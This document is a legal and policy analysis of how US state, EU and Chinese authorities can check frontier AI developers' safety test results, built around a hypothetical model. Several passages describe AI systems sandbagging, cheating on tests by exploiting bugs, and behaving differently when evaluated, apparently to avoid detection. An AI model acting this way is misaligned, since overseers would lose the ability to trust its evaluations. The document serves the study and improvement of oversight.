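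Developers would also point out that an earlier version of the Act, as summarised by Mondaq, required them to record their tests and undergo an annual independent audit. The final Act requires neither, so a court could infer that legislators had decided against outside checks. DIGIT might answer that legislators left it the power to add requirements once it knew which ones it needed. That argument seems good enough to support a rule about documents, but probably not inspections. The Department of Financial Services does examine banks and insurers, but it does so under banking and insurance statutes, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law.

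### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require that an outsider see the evidence. Under its yearly audit rule, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may still make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

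The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Tarnfield chose its own 20% limit and biology problems. If its framework commits Tarnfield to a test with one attempt and no tools, and the auditor finds that Tarnfield ran that test and applied its limit, there is no deviation to report, even if ten attempts with tools would have been far more informative. Auditors can recommend better processes for complying, but the Act doesn't require them to assess whether the framework is any good.

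The Act's wording may let an auditor go further, though. The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which bans false statements as well as requiring the developer to follow the framework. An auditor who reports that Tarnfield has substantially complied is therefore arguably vouching that its published results are not materially false, and could reasonably ask for the test logs first. An auditor who is cautious or wants Tarnfield's business again may prefer a narrower reading. It is also unclear whether the "materials" an auditor may see include access to the model itself, which is needed to repeat the test.

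Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This could let a developer fix problems before anyone has to report them to the state. That is mostly good, although it also gives a dishonest developer time to tidy its records.

The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version and sends the same version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. They can request access to the report, but the redactions still apply. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer decides what to redact and must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, but officials can't easily judge the justification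 without seeing the original.

Legislators seem to have expected some unredacted audit reports to reach the state. The Act exempts these reports, and the auditor's working papers, from public-records requests if the agency or the Attorney General obtains them. The exemption gives officials no right to demand the documents, but it would have little purpose if they could never obtain them. The Attorney General could try to subpoena them. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years, so the report should still exist.

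### Subpoenas and the FTC

State attorneys general can demand documents and sworn testimony before they file a lawsuit, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. California's Attorney General can subpoena records on any matter within the department's jurisdiction. New York's can do so when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in a business, and Illinois's consumer fraud statute lets its Attorney General demand sworn reports and examine records. The laws granting these powers predate the frontier AI laws and so don't mention AI.

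Investigators with subpoena power can often demand records before they have proof of wrongdoing, which puts them in a better position than Patrick Colbeck was in Michigan. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the FTC demand reports from salt producers to see whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Court held that an agency may investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, or even "just because it wants assurance that it is not." The demand must still be relevant, reasonably specific and within the agency's authority. California's supreme court adopted this reasoning in 1961. New York's courts require somewhat more, including some factual basis for the investigation, but a log from a former employee should be enough.

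Such a log is most likely to come from somebody who worked on the tests. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and Illinois has similar protections. The RAISE Act has no such protections, although New York's general labour law protects many whistleblowers. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that in September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, invited workers at AI companies to send her confidential complaints about unsafe or illegal conduct. In November she announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other technology laws, and Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still looking for attorneys.

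An investigator can use a subpoena to obtain existing records and testimony, but generally not to make a company run a new test. The Attorney General's staff could try the biology problems on the public version of T4, but Tarnfield might have changed its safeguards since the original test, and a different score would then prove little. Once a lawsuit begins, discovery rules allow a party to ask to inspect and test things the other side holds. An attorney general might use these rules to have experts repeat the test on the original model, though Tarnfield would oppose the request.

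Officials can use consumer protection law to check whether a company's technical metrics are accurate. In 2024, as Mondaq notes, the Texas Attorney General investigated a healthcare AI company over misleading claims about its product. The company, Pieces Technologies, made software that summarised patients' records for hospitals, and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Attorney General's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed in a settlement to explain how it calculated such numbers.

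The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can order companies to answer written questions even when it doesn't suspect a particular violation. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a long list of questions, including how the company assessed risk and safety before releasing a new language model. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can use such an investigation to obtain internal records that no state frontier law requires a company to file, but opening one doesn't mean that it has found a violation.

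The FTC can also win a case without proving that a claim is false, because it requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. If Tarnfield used its 6% figure to sell T4, the FTC could ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim, and a company that had run no test would have none to offer. But a table in a safety report, which few customers read, might not count as advertising. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception.

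### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its frontier AI framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, arguing that the framework required a model at that level to have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

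OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, though it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy evaluations (tests of something easier to measure that should indicate the same ability) and its own experts' judgement. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation.

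Nobody accused OpenAI of fabricating anything, but the case shows what an authority without investigative powers could not check. It could interpret the framework by reading it, but judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy depends on the proxy tests and how well they predict the real ability. If the authority had to take those results as given, it would have to accept OpenAI's answer about autonomy. With a subpoena, it could demand the test records and the experts' notes, and find out whether anyone had disagreed.

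OpenAI's good faith might help it less than one would expect, because the exception for honest and reasonable statements applies only to the ban on false statements. SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no exception for an honest misreading. A judge might still hesitate to fine a company over an ambiguous sentence, since people are entitled to fair notice of what the law requires. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, and it would be odd if a developer could escape its own rules by drafting them badly. If courts allow that, developers will have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

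SB 53 appears to have led to no public penalties so far, and the laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. A few states have sued, or are considering suing, over AI agents that broke into other companies' websites. According to Legal 500, they have generally relied on consumer protection law. Attorneys general have decades of precedents on deceptive business practices and none on frontier AI frameworks, so they will probably keep using the older laws where they can.

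## What may European and Chinese authorities check?

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's test records and can test the model itself. No state office has either power under the American frontier AI laws. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers who refuse or give misleading answers. But developers don't need its approval to release a model, so most checking will happen when the model is already in use. China requires registration before release, and officials there seem to test chatbots before accepting them.

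The Commission's powers cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The most capable of these are classed as having *systemic risk*, meaning that their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training compute is over the 10^25 threshold, as T4's is. If Tarnfield offered T4 in Europe, it would therefore have to meet extra duties, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission supervises through its AI Office, and the Act treats them as one authority.

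### Demanding records

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect anything first. The request must give its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that answers through its lawyers is still responsible for what they send.

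If the AI Office asked Tarnfield for the logs of every run of its biology test, Tarnfield would have to hand over the 29% run along with the 6% one. If it withheld the worse result, the Commission could fine it for giving an incomplete answer, even if the 6% result was genuine. An American attorney general would have to argue that the 6% result was misleading, which is harder.

The developer still puts the answer together itself, though. For general-purpose models, the Act does not let the Commission search a company's offices or question its engineers. The Commission has wider powers over some finished products. In July 2026, EU lawmakers put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A new provision, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, allows remote and on-site inspections of those companies.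 Officials could therefore visit Tarnfield about a chatbot it built on T4, but Tarnfield would probably object if they used the visit to look for T4's original test logs.

Insiders can help the Commission decide what to ask for. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain about the model's developer. The public has a separate complaints form, but it doesn't cover model developers' duties.

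### When the Commission may test a model

Before the AI Office evaluates a model, it must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Board gives its view but has no veto. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, at least one of these conditions must also hold:

- The Office wants to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
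- The Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and the model is one with systemic risk.

Neither condition requires evidence that a developer has lied or broken the law. One possible trigger under the Act is a "qualified alert", a warning to the Office about a specific risk from the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Act allows investigations of systemic risk "in particular" after an alert, which implies that the Office can also start one without it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* therefore seems too narrow in presenting the alert as one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

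What counts as insufficient information is less clear. If Tarnfield answers every question fully but the answers may be false, it will say that the Office has all the information it asked for. The Office can reply that it can't assess compliance from a figure it can't check. The Office's argument is better, since otherwise a developer could prevent an evaluation by inventing a complete set of records, but the EU's courts haven't yet considered the point. For a model like T4, the Office could avoid the argument by relying on systemic risk instead, without first requesting information.

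Once an evaluation begins, the Commission can rerun the biology test, with tools and ten attempts, or appoint independent experts to do so. Before an evaluation, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but it doesn't have to.

### Access to weights and internal reasoning

The value of such an evaluation depends on how much of the model the experts can see. The Act mentions access through an API (a way for software to send the model questions) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." It does not mention a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Developers guard these closely because anyone who steals them can run the model.

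On 12 March 2026, the Commission published draft rules that filled in the list. They covered weights, the computers hosting the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed this. Uuk (2026), its head of European policy, argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that questioning a model through an API can miss systemic risks.

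Uuk's main example was an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk concluded that nobody could have detected sandbagging without seeing the reasoning the model produces before it answers. He probably overstates this a little, since testers can also retrain a model on similar problems and see whether its score jumps. But they would need the weights or something equivalent to do so, so the example supports his wider argument for deeper access.

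The European Commission adopted the final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July, and they came into force on 10 August. They keep the weights, the hosting computers and the system state on the list but don't name internal reasoning. The Commission may still request "all levels of access granted to employees", and more if appropriate, so it can ask to read T4's reasoning if Tarnfield's engineers can. The same phrase probably covers versions of a model without its safeguards. Uuk had wanted the rules to mention these versions expressly, because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them.

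Developers could still make two arguments against a request for weights. Access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Tarnfield could argue that an API is enough to repeat a biology test. It could also argue that the Commission has given itself more power than the Act allows, since implementing rules can't extend the law they implement. The second argument looks weak because the Act lists source code, which is also highly sensitive, as one example of what the Commission may ask for, and leaves the list open.

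The final rules also allow the Commission to require a developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that can watch the tests could adjust the model to do well on them. The developer must also make sure that technical limits, such as slow responses, don't seriously hinder the tests.

The Commission accepted some of Uuk's other criticisms. He had objected that the draft didn't require outside experts to declare conflicts of interest. The final rules do, and they let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. But the Commission has to look back only 12 months at an expert's contracts with developers, whereas the EU's medicines agency looks back three years at employment in the industry. The rules also don't set a minimum length for an evaluation. They don't require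 the Commission to publish its findings either, so Europeans may never learn whether a model they use did worse in the Commission's tests than in the developer's.

### Orders and fines

An evaluation also affects what the European Commission can order. *Article 93* lets it request steps to reduce a model's risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, so it can't request them just because Tarnfield's paperwork looks bad. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although these measures are more drastic. The Commission may request any measure under the article only "where necessary and appropriate", and a court would probably want good evidence before upholding a recall.

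The July rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find *prima facie* (on a first examination of the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act.

Developers can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission makes these binding, it may declare that it has no further grounds for action. Such a declaration could resemble a certificate, but it would rest on the developer's promises as well as its past results.

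European fines are much larger than those in the American states. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so it could fine Tarnfield for a careless error in its scoring script as well as for an invented number.

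The article penalises a developer that fails to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It is unclear whether the quoted words cover information that the Commission never requested. If Tarnfield volunteers a table containing a false figure, its lawyers will say that the article concerns only answers to requests. The Commission could avoid this dispute by formally requesting the same table. Tarnfield would then have to repeat the false figure, correct it or refuse to answer, and it could be fined for repeating it or refusing.

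The Commission generally has five years from the misconduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

### The model report under the Code of Practice

Some developers send the AI Office much of this evidence without waiting for a request, because they have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code, published in July 2025, to help developers comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signatories with a systemic-risk model agree to submit a *model report* on its safety and security.

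In the report, a developer explains which systemic risks it identified, how it tested for them, what it did to reduce them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer also includes any reports from external evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers submit the report before release and update it as risks change. The Code lets a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report on time. Neither the Code nor the Act requires the developer to wait for the Office to approve the report.

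Developers must provide more raw evidence under the Code than under the American laws. For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the testers' prompts and the model's responses, and many more if the Office requests them. The samples would let an expert notice that T4's testers had used oddly easy questions or marked good answers wrong. They protect less well against fabricated results, because the developer draws the samples itself. Signatories also agree to keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, so an EU investigator is less likely than a New York State investigator to find that the developer has lawfully deleted the evidence.

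The Commission may look behind a model report in the same way as any other document. Submitting the report doesn't create a presumption that the developer complies with the Act, and neither does following the Code. Developers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a *harmonised standard*, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard does create a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers.

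Signing the Code still has advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which makes its demands more predictable. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. This could make officials slower to question a signatory's report. But a company that fabricates results is breaking the Code, so it shouldn't benefit much from having signed.

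### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

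The Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a developer. Companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system that the Office supervises, though they can be fined for a false answer. But for models, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reported that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq's more detailed account gives the same number for questions about training data, so it's uncertain how many developers had to answer questions about safety. The Commission has not named the companies it questioned.

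In November it also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It doesn't seem to have announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92 so far. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

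### High-risk systems and outside certifiers

The Act has separate rules for finished AI systems that make or influence important decisions about people. These *high-risk* systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. The rules resemble certification, but the developer usually certifies its own system.

For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own quality system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act. No outsider has to see the evidence before the system goes on sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, shows that the documentation must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. National authorities can demand these records later. They can also see the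 source code, but only if they need it and have first exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

The EU requires some AI systems to be assessed by outside certifiers called notified bodies, which it also uses for medical devices. A developer of biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces in a crowd, must use one unless it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, notes that the requirement also applies when no such standards are available. AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs an outside assessment if the law on that product requires one.

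Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body assessing a biometric system starts with the documents. It may get full access to the training and test data where this is relevant and necessary, and may ask the developer for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate."

That duty is clearer than the one in *Schmitt*, which depended on evidence that a device might not comply. A notified body under the AI Act must act whenever it is dissatisfied, even if only because a test was badly designed. But the body itself decides whether it is satisfied, and a careless one may be satisfied too easily.

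A notified body may access the trained model only if it needs to do so to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means and gives reasons for its request. A developer could use these conditions to delay an inspection for a long time. But the notified body can run ordinary tests without the system's weights, so the restriction matters most when it suspects that the system behaves differently under examination.

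After certification, the notified body audits the developer periodically. It may enter the places where the developer designs and tests its systems, and may run further tests. Unlike the current rules on medical devices, the annex doesn't require unannounced visits, although a developer can hide a false test log even more easily than PIP could hide its drums of silicone.

Lawmakers have also made the Commission responsible both for some of these certificates and for investigating the companies that hold them. Under the European Commission's amended *Article 75*, the AI Office is in charge of outside assessments for the high-risk systems it supervises, and must entrust the work to notified bodies acting on its behalf. If a body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

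None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The July 2026 amendments postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

### Registration in China

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The rules, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, don't cover models that companies use only internally. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

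In China, the developer assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published instructions for these assessments in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 instructions, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws at least 1,000 at random and has people check the service's answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

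Rules from 2018 on security assessments of online services let Chinese officials inspect a company on site if they consider it necessary after reading its report. The Interim Measures also require developers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. Read alone, the 2022 rules on registering algorithms, which the Interim Measures rely on, might seem to oblige officials to accept the results, because they say that the regulator "shall" register an applicant within 30 working days if its materials are complete. Georgia's election boards have a similar duty.

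In practice, officials do seem to run their own tests first. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies had to submit their models for government review. Local officials asked the models large batches of questions and examined their training data and safety processes. An employee of a Hangzhou company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. The newspaper relied on people involved in the reviews, and the procedure may have changed since 2024. The regulator hasn't published a pass mark for its own tests, so applicants can't easily tell how much their self-assessment counts.

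Chinese officials therefore look behind the submission before accepting it, which the EU does not require for any general-purpose model. But many of their questions concern politics, and the 31 risks in the 2024 instructions are largely about forbidden content, discrimination, privacy and unfair business practices. T4 could pass by politely refusing the examiners' questions, even if it was able to solve 29% of Tarnfield's biology problems.

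A company that registers with false materials can lose its registration. In serious cases, the 2022 rules also allow a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000. Losing the registration would be far worse than the fine for a company whose business depends on a public chatbot.

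## How can submitted evaluation results be false, and how would a certifier find out?

An authority that can demand Tarnfield's records still needs to know what to look for. A score can be misleading in at least seven ways, only one of which always involves lying.

### Seven ways for a score to mislead

The simplest kind of false result is invented data. For example, Tarnfield might never have run the biology test, or T4 might have solved 58 problems while someone recorded 12. At least one person at the company has to know the result is false, although the officer who signs may not.

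Omitted runs are harder to judge. If Tarnfield ran the test five times and filed only the lowest score, every answer behind that score is still real. Engineers also throw out runs for good reasons, such as a crashed server or a garbled prompt. The certifier has to determine whether Tarnfield would have kept a discarded run if it had liked the result, and may not be able to tell from the records.

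The tested model may also differ from the released one. Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier developers keep many versions of their models at once, including some adapted for particular customers and some used only by their own staff. Even with the same weights, T4 can become more dangerous after testing if Tarnfield gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Tarnfield would be fabricating a result if it knowingly tested a less dangerous version and filed the score as T4's. Changing T4 a week after an honest test would not be fabrication, though the filing might then be out of date.

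Results can also be false because the developer didn't test hard enough. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe an assumption behind current safety testing: if testers can't get a model to do well on their problems, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. That holds only if the testers tried hard enough, and if a model that fails their problems would also fail at the real task. A company has good reason to try hard when it wants a high score to advertise a model, but in a safety filing it wants a low score on weapons biology. Intent is very difficult to prove, because stopping after one attempt per problem looks the same whether Tarnfield wanted to save money or to keep the score down.

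Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review them. They also want development halted if the justifications are inadequate, which could stop a lot of work because they think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. But an authority could require developers to list their assumptions without adopting the halt. If Tarnfield has to write that a single attempt without tools is a fair measure of what T4 can do, an expert can test that claim, and Tarnfield can't later deny making it.

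Leaked test questions usually raise scores, because a model trained on them may have memorized the answers. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this errs on the safe side by making T4 look more dangerous than it is. On a test of safeguards, it makes T4 look safer than it is, because T4 may have learned to refuse the exact requests that testers use while still answering slightly different ones. Leaks can easily happen by accident, since test questions circulate online and developers train on enormous amounts of text, but a developer could also train on the questions deliberately.

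Finally, a developer can file a misleading score in good faith in two ways. Its model may, without the developer knowing, behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Or somebody may make a mistake, like the bug in Tarnfield's scoring script.

### How much room honest reporting leaves

In June 2026, the evaluator METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow.

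METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative tasks.

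A developer could put the lowest figure in a safety filing and the highest in an advertisement without inventing either. Which rule suits a safety regulator is also debatable. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does the assigned work. But a regulator might well be interested in a model's ability to circumvent the rules of its own test, and the 11.3-hour figure does not measure that skill.

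Scores can vary just as much when nobody cheats. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the tests used different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. The reasoning setting also affected the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% on low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with no reasoning effort.

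Both harnesses have a sensible purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare different companies' models under the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the other approach. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on two features that it already uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI obviously preferred the higher score, but ChatGPT's users do get the model with those features.

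A score can mislead when people repeat it without the conditions under which it was measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, although the second figure came from the Standard harness. The outlet admitted making the same comparison in its own coverage.

If the Office of AI Safety reruns Tarnfield's test and gets 29% instead of 6%, that does not prove fraud, because the gap is smaller than the one between Astra's two headline scores. The Office should first compare the settings, which it can do only if Tarnfield had to state them: the exact version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, the scoring rule and how many times it ran the test. A large mismatch under the same stated settings is much more suspicious. If Tarnfield lied about the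 settings, it fabricated the result, even if T4 did score 6% in some other test.

None of these disputes involves a documented fabrication by a frontier developer. Nor does the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which critics accused OpenAI of misreading its own framework. But these cases are too few to show that no developer has fabricated a safety filing. The American filing duties are also new, the offices that receive the filings can't demand raw logs, and a competent fabrication would leave little in the filing for an outsider to notice.

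### Which check finds what

The table pairs each kind of falsity with the checks most likely to reveal it.

| What is wrong | Does the developer intend it? | Most useful check | What can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Always | Raw logs; rerunning part of the test | Forged logs |
| Omitted runs | Sometimes | A full list of runs; interviews | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Different model tested | Sometimes | Confirming the model's identity | Later changes to tools or filters |
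| Weak testing effort | Sometimes | Repeating the test with more attempts and tools | Techniques the certifier doesn't know |
| Leaked questions | Sometimes | Secret questions | Questions that leak after use |
| Model behaves differently under test | Not usually | Access to its reasoning and weights | Behaviour that leaves no visible sign |
| Honest error | Never | Raw logs; recalculating the score | Mistakes in the answer key |

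In a *consistency review*, an official checks the filing for internal inconsistencies and compares it with the developer's framework and with results for earlier models. This check takes the least effort, but it isn't in the table because it can raise doubts about almost anything without settling them. For example, if T4's predecessor solved 15% of the biology problems and T4 is better at everything else, T4's reported score of 6% needs an explanation.

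The review can only find contradictions, though, and it is hard to contradict a vague promise. If Tarnfield had promised only to take "appropriate" measures against "severe" risks, neither 6% nor 29% would be inconsistent with its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about significant steps like pausing development. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding ones from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a company's practice may be better than its documents.

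Raw logs contain far more than a score, including the time of each run, the settings and T4's actual answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that both scored below 0.5%. OpenAI says this analysis inspired it to read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, which showed that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning. The score alone would have suggested that the model was bad at puzzles.

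A dishonest developer can forge logs, but the logs must contain hundreds of answers that T4 could plausibly have written. A certifier with access to T4 can check whether it would produce them. This check is complicated by the fact that the same model can give slightly different output on different machines. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to verify a model's output despite that variation.

Interviews are most useful for learning what was never recorded. The engineers who ran the biology test know how often they ran it and why they stopped. An engineer who would never volunteer that information might still answer a direct question about it, and interviewing colleagues separately makes it harder for them to keep an invented story consistent.

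If the certifier repeats the test with the same 200 problems, any leak will affect the result again. The certifier needs new problems of similar difficulty that Tarnfield has never seen. A much better score on the old problems than on the new ones would suggest a leak. The new problems stay secret only if the developer can't watch the test, which is one reason the European Commission may order developers to switch off their logging.

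A certifier can confirm which model it is testing by using a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of T4's weights would almost certainly change the hash. Tarnfield could put the hash in its filing, and an inspector with access to the company's servers could check that the released model matches. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using statistical signatures to compare how the tested and released models behave. Neither method fully covers the model's tools, filters and instructions, so the certifier also needs a record of them.

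A model that behaves differently when tested is the hardest problem to deal with. Detecting this may require the deeper access that the European Commission can request, but Uuk notes that outside evaluators typically get access only through an API. METR had somewhat more access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards.

METR found it partly reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think that testing before release can settle whether a model has done so without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A certifier might therefore be wrong to ask only for a clean result.

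### How many answers to recheck

Rechecking every answer takes a lot of work, so a certifier will often want to check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the answers is false, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of missing, so *n* checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of finding at least one false answer. If 5% of the answers are false, 59 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. This hardly depends on the length of the test, so 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 answers as for 1,000.

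Larger falsifications take even fewer checks to detect. To report 12 solved problems instead of 58, Tarnfield would have to falsify at least 46 of its 200 results, or 23%. Checking 12 results at random would give the Office about a 96% chance of finding at least one that was falsified.

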